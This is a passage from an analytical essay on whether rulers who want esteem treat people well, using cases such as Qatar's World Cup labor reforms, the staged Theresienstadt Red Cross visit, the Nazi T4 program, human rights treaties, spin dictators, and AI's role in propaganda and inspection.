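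Steinert and Smidt estimate that each extra UN letter increased repression of civil society organizations by 6.5 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the repression scores vary. Using the same method, they found an increase in reprisals against people who had cooperated with the UN. They also surveyed 66 organizations in 15 countries. Many said their relations with the government had worsened after they complained, and very few reported improvement. Only about one in seven of the organizations they approached took part, but media reports from India also showed more repression of organizations after UN letters named them.

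The backlash occurred in democracies as well as dictatorships, so it does not depend on a ruler being free from elections. Steinert and Smidt think that governments mainly want to deter further complaints. Even a ruler who feared only embarrassment abroad could have this motive. If he could identify every informant, his desire for esteem would give him a reason to silence the people who most needed help.

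### Qatar and the World Cup

Qatar's migrant workers could not vote or join a union, and risked deportation if they went on strike. Under the sponsorship system, they needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. After FIFA chose Qatar in December 2010 to host the 2022 men's World Cup, journalists and trade unions began to publicize how the workers lived and died.

The most important reforms took most of the decade. In 2014 trade unionists filed a complaint with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. The complaint could have led to a formal inquiry, but the ILO closed the case in November 2017, after Qatar agreed to a program of reforms. Between 2018 and 2020, Qatar let most workers leave the country without their employers' permission, and in 2020 it also let them change jobs without that permission. In 2021, when many of the people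 who had built the stadiums had already gone home, it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month (about $275), plus food and housing, and banned outdoor work for more of the summer.

These laws had measurable effects. The ILO reported in 2022 that the minimum wage had raised the basic pay of about 280,000 people, or 13 percent of the workforce, and that the government had approved more than 300,000 job changes. Clinics that served workers treated 351 patients for heat-related illness that summer, down from 1,520 two years earlier, though a decline in construction may explain some of the drop. A government fund had also paid workers about $320 million, mostly in wages that many employers were still failing to pay.

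In Qatar, the migrant workers whom foreign visitors and journalists watched most closely got the most protection. Stadium workers had better housing and stricter safety rules, and some got back the illegal fees they had paid recruiters. But stadium workers made up only about 2 percent of the country's migrant workers. Domestic workers in private homes were much harder to see, and many still worked long hours without a day off.

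The emir did not face an election or a serious revolt, but he could have lost the right to host the tournament or faced the ILO inquiry. Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states had also imposed an embargo on Qatar in June 2017, which gave him a pressing reason to seek allies elsewhere. The reforms are therefore good evidence that foreign attention can help people who have almost no power, but weaker evidence that a ruler would help them for his reputation alone. The criticism also caused resentment. A few weeks before the tournament, the emir complained that no other host had faced such a campaign, and his labor minister said that calls for a new fund to compensate injured workers and the families of the dead were a publicity stunt.

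The laws and the ILO office remained after the visitors left, but Amnesty International reported in November 2023 that progress had largely stalled. Some employers still demanded that workers get their consent before changing jobs, or falsely accused workers who left of running away. In 2024 FIFA announced a $50 million legacy fund for the tournament, but it gave the money to international programs for health, refugees and other causes and set none aside to compensate the workers or their families. Migrants in Qatar still could not form a union, so they relied on officials to enforce the new laws, and far fewer foreigners were now checking whether officials did.

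## How cheaply appearances can replace good treatment

A ruler who wants people to think well of him can satisfy that desire cosmetically by staging good treatment for visitors, hiding bad treatment, promising to behave better, or controlling what people say about him. These methods fool different people and fail in different ways. Staging has to convince the visitors, while hiding works only if nobody looks. A promise wins him praise before anyone can know whether he will keep it. Controlling what people say can stop those who know the truth from telling one another.

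### The visit to Theresienstadt

In November 1941 the SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, turned the Czech fortress town of Terezín into Theresienstadt, a ghetto for Jews. About 35,000 people died there of hunger and disease, and the SS sent most of the others on to killing centers and other ghettos. In October 1943 the Germans deported more than 450 Danish Jews to Theresienstadt, and Denmark's king, government and Red Cross pressed for a visit. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt* explains that German diplomats worried about Germany's standing in Denmark and Sweden. The army wanted Denmark to stay quiet and Sweden to keep selling Germany ball bearings. The regime therefore wanted to look humane as a means to other ends.

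Holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes how prisoners repaired the ghetto's streets and planted roses in a square that Jews had not previously been allowed to enter. The ghetto also gained shops, cafés, a bandstand and a school where no lessons were ever held. Much of the indoor work was on ground-floor rooms along the route the visitors would take. The work took months but cost the SS little, because prisoners did it. To make the ghetto look less crowded, the SS deported 7,503 people, many of them old, sick or disabled, to Auschwitz between May 16 and 18, 1944. Only 385 of the deportees survived the war.

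On June 23 Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), toured the ghetto for eight hours with two Danish officials. They saw a soccer game and a children's opera, while disabled prisoners had to stay out of sight. The historian Silvia Goldbaum Tarabini Fracapane writes that the Danish prisoners had been told how to behave and threatened with deportation if they revealed the real conditions. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had a bruise under one eye when the SS made him play the town's mayor.

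None of the visitors exposed the deception. The two Danes wrote guarded reports that expressed sympathy for the prisoners. Rossel wrote that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" whose prisoners were not normally sent elsewhere, although the SS had already deported tens of thousands of people from it.

It is unclear whether Rossel believed this. The museum says the show fooled the inspectors, partly because they had expected to see people starving in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. In a 2026 article for the ICRC, its historian Daniel Palmieri argues that Rossel was not fooled. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report and made sarcastic remarks to his Nazi guides. He also took five of his 38 photographs of a fire drill, which Palmieri thinks may have been a hint that the scene was a farce. This reading of the photographs is speculative, and Rossel refused to retract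 his report when a filmmaker interviewed him in 1979.

The ICRC had good reason to be suspicious, whatever Rossel believed. The Germans had postponed the visit five times, and they did not let him talk to prisoners in private, which the ICRC normally insisted on. In 1943 a German Red Cross official who had seen the ghetto privately described severe overcrowding and hunger. Nine days before the visit, a Czechoslovak diplomat gave the ICRC a report by two Auschwitz escapees. It described how the SS had gassed thousands of people from Theresienstadt that March. Palmieri thinks the ICRC went ahead partly because it feared losing any chance to visit other camps. Staging can therefore work even on an audience that doubts what it sees, if that audience has reasons to stay silent.

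The ICRC did at least deny the Germans some of the publicity they wanted. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* describes a September 1944 message explaining that the ICRC would not publish its delegate's impressions, partly because the Germans might use them as propaganda.

The visit may have led to more deaths than the deportations that preceded it. At Auschwitz the SS kept a separate camp for families from Theresienstadt, perhaps to show them to the Red Cross too. The historians Miroslav Kárný and Otto Dov Kulka, both survivors of Theresienstadt, argue that after Rossel's report the ICRC did not press to see Auschwitz, so the SS no longer had a use for the family camp. In July the SS murdered about 6,500 of its prisoners. That autumn it deported more than 18,000 others from Theresienstadt, including most of the people who had appeared in a propaganda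 film that portrayed life there as pleasant.

The preparations gave the prisoners who stayed a better summer, which one survivor remembered as their best time in the ghetto. The Danes did best. The SS never sent them to Auschwitz, their country kept sending them food parcels, and about nine in ten survived. Outsiders had asked about the Danes in particular and kept asking. The same outside attention gave the SS a reason to send 7,503 other prisoners away.

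### Doubts about the Potemkin villages

The most famous example of staging may never have happened. In 1787 Catherine the Great and several foreign ambassadors toured southern lands that Russia had recently conquered. Her minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up sham villages along the river they traveled, filled them with his men dressed as peasants, and moved everything downstream overnight. Georg von Helbig, a Saxon diplomat who had not been on the journey, spread the story a decade later in a biography based on rumors he had heard at court.

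Potemkin's biographer Simon Sebag Montefiore considers the tale of the Potemkin villages largely fictional. The Russian scholar Aleksandr Panchenko concluded from letters and memoirs that Potemkin decorated real towns and did not hide that he had done so. Catherine knew him too well to be easily fooled, so any deception was probably meant for the ambassadors.

The story also shows that observers can be too suspicious. Potemkin built real towns and a real fleet, yet people remember him for fakes. If observers assume that every improvement is fake, a ruler gains little esteem by making real ones.

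### A killing program that became less visible

In 1939 Hitler authorized doctors to kill disabled people they considered incurable, in a program historians call T4 after the address of its Berlin office. The victims depended completely on the institutions where they lived, and the regime regarded them as a useless expense. But many had relatives whose cooperation the regime needed.

Martin (2013), in *Euthanasia tactics*, notes that Hitler refused to legalize the euthanasia program because the German people would not have supported it. *From Euthanasia to the Final Solution* (Friedlander) describes how much work it took to keep the program secret. The organizers invented several front organizations, including a charitable foundation that transported patients to their deaths. Doctors signed false death certificates, and clerks sent families condolence letters with false dates.

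The secret leaked anyway. People who lived near the killing centers saw full buses arrive and smoke rise from the crematoria. Some families read that a relative had died of appendicitis, though surgeons had removed his appendix years before. Church leaders protested privately to officials for months with little result. On August 3, 1941, the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, denounced the killings as murder in a sermon and warned that soldiers who came home disabled could be next. People copied the sermon and passed it around Germany. Three weeks after the sermon, Hitler ordered a halt.

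By then doctors had gassed 70,273 people, according to records cited in Bush's *August 24* (2016). The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Euthanasia" Killings* says that Hitler was responding in part to Galen. The Conversation (2023) instead says that the program had reached its quota of 70,000 victims. Most of its staff then went to work on the murder of Europe's Jews. The quota is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. In January 1941 the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, had written in his diary that 40,000 patients were gone and 60,000 still had to go, which suggests that the organizers had raised their target to 100,000.

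The halt applied only to the gassing of adult patients. Doctors continued to kill disabled children. In ordinary hospitals, doctors and nurses also killed adults through overdoses, starvation and neglect, because these deaths were easier to pass off as natural. *Decentralised "euthanasia"*, an article on the website of the Berlin memorial to the victims, estimates that about 90,000 patients died in this way by 1945. On these figures, the killing slowed from about 3,500 people a month to about 2,000, but more than half of the victims died after the halt.

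Galen's protest may therefore have saved some lives, but it also gave the organizers a reason to kill less conspicuously. The protest had an effect partly because of who objected. Hitler left the bishop alone during the war to avoid alienating German Catholics, who were working in the arms factories and fighting in the Soviet Union. Less prominent people lost their jobs or their lives for passing on his sermon. Martin adds that Galen said much less on behalf of the Jews.

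### What a signature on a treaty is worth

Making a promise is even easier than staging or hiding, at least on the day a ruler makes it. Suppose that signing a treaty against torture brings any ruler 5 units of esteem. If he can break it without penalty, kind and cruel rulers will both sign, and observers can't tell from the signatures who is kind. If breaking it loses him 8 units, a ruler who intends to keep torturing people would end up 3 units worse off by signing, so he will refuse. A signature is then good evidence of a ruler's intentions. When rulers can break a promise without penalty, sensible observers should stop admiring them for making it, though observers may still think worse of those who refuse.

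Most human rights treaties are close to the first case. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton and the sociologist Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared treaty membership with repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. They found that ratification often wasn't associated with better treatment and was sometimes associated with worse treatment. They argue that many governments ratify to look good, and that signing may even make it easier for a government to continue its abuses. But governments whose citizens had more links to international organizations tended to behave better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think treaties help indirectly by giving these organizations a standard to cite.

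The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a more favorable conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that a treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organize. For this to work, people need both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. They often have less reason in stable democracies and little chance in stable dictatorships. Simmons found the clearest benefits in countries between these extremes, such as those moving toward democracy.

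Some of the disagreement may come from the data. Human rights monitors have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they count as abuse, so a government's record can look worse even if its conduct has not changed. When the political scientist Christopher Fariss (2014) adjusted for this, the correlation between ratifying the UN convention against torture and respect for human rights changed from negative to positive. This does not prove that ratifying improves conduct, since governments that already intend to improve may be more willing to ratify.

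The Soviet Union's experience fits parts of both accounts. In 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration that combined promises about human rights with recognition of Europe's postwar borders, which Soviet leaders wanted. The physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents then formed a group in Moscow to report the government's violations of those promises. Orlov could now cite the declaration, but it did not protect him, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in exile.

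On Simmons's account, then, treaties have the least effect in the countries most like one whose ruler needs nobody. His subjects would have strong reason to hold him to a treaty but almost no means of doing so.

### Pledges by billionaires and an AI company

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett began asking other billionaires to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* counts 256 individuals, couples and families who have signed. The pledge is public but has no legal force, so a signer who ignores it mainly risks their reputation.

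The institute reviewed their progress in 2025. Of the 57 original American signers, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Of 22 signers who had died, eight had fulfilled the pledge (Fortune, 2025). The wealth of the original signers who are still billionaires had grown by 283 percent (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025). A signer whose fortune grew that much could give away half of it and still have almost twice what he had when he signed.

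These numbers make the signers look somewhat worse than they are. Living signers have not broken the pledge, because they can still leave the money to charity when they die. The 283 percent figure also leaves out anyone who has given away enough to stop being a billionaire. But much of what signers have given has not yet reached a working charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reports that almost 80 percent of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations. Fortune (2025) adds that a share also went to donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants later. A signer can thus win credit for generosity while keeping considerable influence over the money.

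Signing the pledge also doesn't reliably show who gives. George Soros never signed, but by Forbes's estimate he has given away 76 percent of his wealth. Buffett, who helped found the pledge, has given more in dollars but only 30 percent of his wealth. Still, the institute could check whether signers kept the pledge because it was clear who they were and how much they had promised. A vaguer promise to be generous would have been safer for them because it would have been harder to check.

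Some of the companies that might one day control very powerful AI have made promises too. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers went ahead. It also said that governments had been slow to adopt common rules. It committed instead to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and its plans for reducing them.

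That November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

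Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, and it announced the change openly, so critics could object. But competition makes such a promise hard to keep, and a company can make the same argument whenever keeping its word would put it behind. Anthropic could revise its commitment because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. The case does not show whether Anthropic meant the promise in 2023. Someone who controls powerful AI can sincerely promise to look after other people and still change his mind once he learns what he would have to give up.

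### Dictators who manage their popularity

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats stay in power mainly by controlling information. Older dictators, whom they call fear dictators, killed or jailed large numbers of opponents and wanted everyone to know it. A spin dictator pretends to be a competent democratic leader. He holds elections, lets a few critical newspapers survive, and harasses opponents with lawsuits or tax charges that don't look political.

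Guriev and Treisman classified autocrats partly by how many people they killed or imprisoned for political reasons and whether they tolerated any opposition. Fear dictators fell from about 60 percent of those who came to power in the 1970s to less than 10 percent of those who came to power in the 2000s, while spin dictators rose from 13 percent to 53 percent. The rest in each group were mixed cases.

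This change probably spared many lives, so concern for appearances can do some good even when rulers are insincere. But Guriev and Treisman attribute it largely to practical pressures. Modern economies need educated workers, who are harder to terrorize without damaging the economy, and foreign investors and governments may punish open brutality. A ruler with an automated economy would feel less of this pressure. Rulers can also go back to ruling by fear. Vladimir Putin was, by Guriev and Treisman's account, a spin dictator for much of his rule, but he turned to open repression when he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

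Peru's government paid heavily to control the news in the 1990s. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept receipts and videotapes. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to compare the bribes. A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician, and one channel received as much as $1.5 million a month. Montesinos evidently considered television the greatest danger to the government.

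Montesinos did not bother to bribe Canal N, a small cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a leaked tape of him handing cash to a congressman. Other channels picked up the story, and Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months. The deception had fooled much of the public, but many insiders knew about it because they had taken part, so one leak and one station he did not control were enough to expose it.

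Censorship also works on people who could easily get around it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software for reading blocked foreign websites. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But students whom the researchers encouraged to read such news for a few months kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government. Many students had not missed the information because they did not know it would interest them.

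### What AI does for deceivers and inspectors

The Chinese government has relied on large numbers of employees to flatter it online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that these employees wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens, mostly to praise the country and distract people from arguments. AI could write that many posts for about $45,000 a year, if each post took 100 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and a million tokens cost $1.

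AI could also read every message in a country, while human censors have had to choose which ones to read. In an earlier study, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but deleted posts that might bring people into the streets. This suggests that the government feared revolt more than insults. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to censor, but if he was vain, he could still use AI to delete every insult.

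Perhaps the most important change is that a deception would need fewer people. T4 depended on drivers, nurses and clerks, and Montesinos depended on the people he bribed. Any of them could have talked. If AI systems forged the records and robots ran the institutions, the ruler might be the only person who knew about the deception.

However, outsiders have become much better at seeing into closed countries. In 2020 journalists at BuzzFeed News noticed that the Chinese company Baidu had blanked out parts of its satellite maps of Xinjiang, where the government was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims. They looked at the hidden places in other companies' images, which helped them find the camps and identify more than 260 fortified compounds. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night in satellite images, and estimated that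 autocracies exaggerate their growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 2 percent would report 2.7 percent.

AI also reduces the work this kind of checking takes, and it could make inspections harder to stage. The visitors to Theresienstadt followed a single route that the SS had chosen and rehearsed. If a ruler is starving 1 percent of his districts, inspectors who visit 300 districts at random have about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of the starving ones. Human inspectors could rarely manage so many visits, but machines could, provided the ruler let them in and did not punish people for talking to them.

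Fabrication can weaken real evidence, because a guilty ruler can dismiss that evidence as fake. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had only read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. But the researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were much rarer.

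AI makes it easier for rulers to fake good treatment, which makes faking it more tempting than providing it unless AI also makes exposure more likely. Whether it does depends on who can use AI. If several rulers had advanced AI, each could inspect the others and publish the findings, though people might dismiss them as a rival's propaganda. If one ruler controlled all the satellites, cameras and AI systems, better detection would help only him, and he would use it mostly to find people trying to expose him.

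### Is good treatment the simplest way to be liked?

The optimist in the 2026 debate thought that the simplest way to be liked is to give people what they want, and that a superintelligent adviser would know that beating people does not improve their morale.

He has a good case when the ruler wants to impress the same people he is treating well or badly. The prisoners in Theresienstadt knew they were hungry, even though the SS could mislead Rossel about their food. Spin dictators face a similar limit. Treisman (2011) found that the approval ratings of Putin and his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, closely followed what Russians thought of the economy.

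People know their own lives much better than they know what their ruler could have done for them. They may also know little about a group he neglects in a distant region, and he can please the majority without helping that group. If he wants the esteem of foreigners or posterity, they may be easier to deceive because they do not live with the results of his rule.

A ruler could instead have his AI engineer people's admiration, which the optimist thought need not do much harm in itself. The optimist expected basically good rulers to allow free thought because controlling people's minds seems obviously evil, but it may not seem evil to a ruler who thinks of it as education. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school textbooks meant to shape students' political views. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared students who had used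 the old and new books and found that the new ones made students trust the government more and free markets less. A superintelligence that tutored every child could probably shape their views far more.

Engineered admiration that was harmless at first could also do harm later, because the ruler could no longer tell from people's opinions that something had gone wrong. A generous ruler might make everyone love him, lose interest in them 50 years later, and hear no complaints.

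### Approval that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a government has to offer the people it rules some justification of its power, because otherwise it is merely coercing them. But he argued that their acceptance of the justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). He called this the critical theory principle.

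Williams's principle clearly rules out the speech that the SS made Eppstein give. It does not rule out gratitude for food or medicine, as long as people are grateful because these things helped them. Most cases are harder because, as Williams knew, it can be difficult to say what produced a belief. Democracies, for example, also teach children to respect their constitutions. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it.

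Fujimori's supporters faced something like this test when Peruvians learned about the bribes. Many turned against him, but others still credited him with ending hyperinflation and defeating a brutal insurgency. His daughter Keiko reached the presidential runoff in 2011, 2016 and 2021. Some of his popularity evidently did not depend on bribed television, although his supporters may also have been slow to give up beliefs it had helped form.

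Advanced AI could let a ruler defeat the test by having his subjects raised to love him and to be glad of that upbringing. They would go on admiring him even after learning exactly how they came to do so. By Williams's principle their acceptance would still not count, because the ruler's power had produced both the admiration and their contentment with it.

A ruler who wanted approval that clearly met Williams's principle would have to get it from people whose schooling, news and food he did not control. If he ruled the whole world, there would be no such people unless he deliberately gave some of his subjects that independence.
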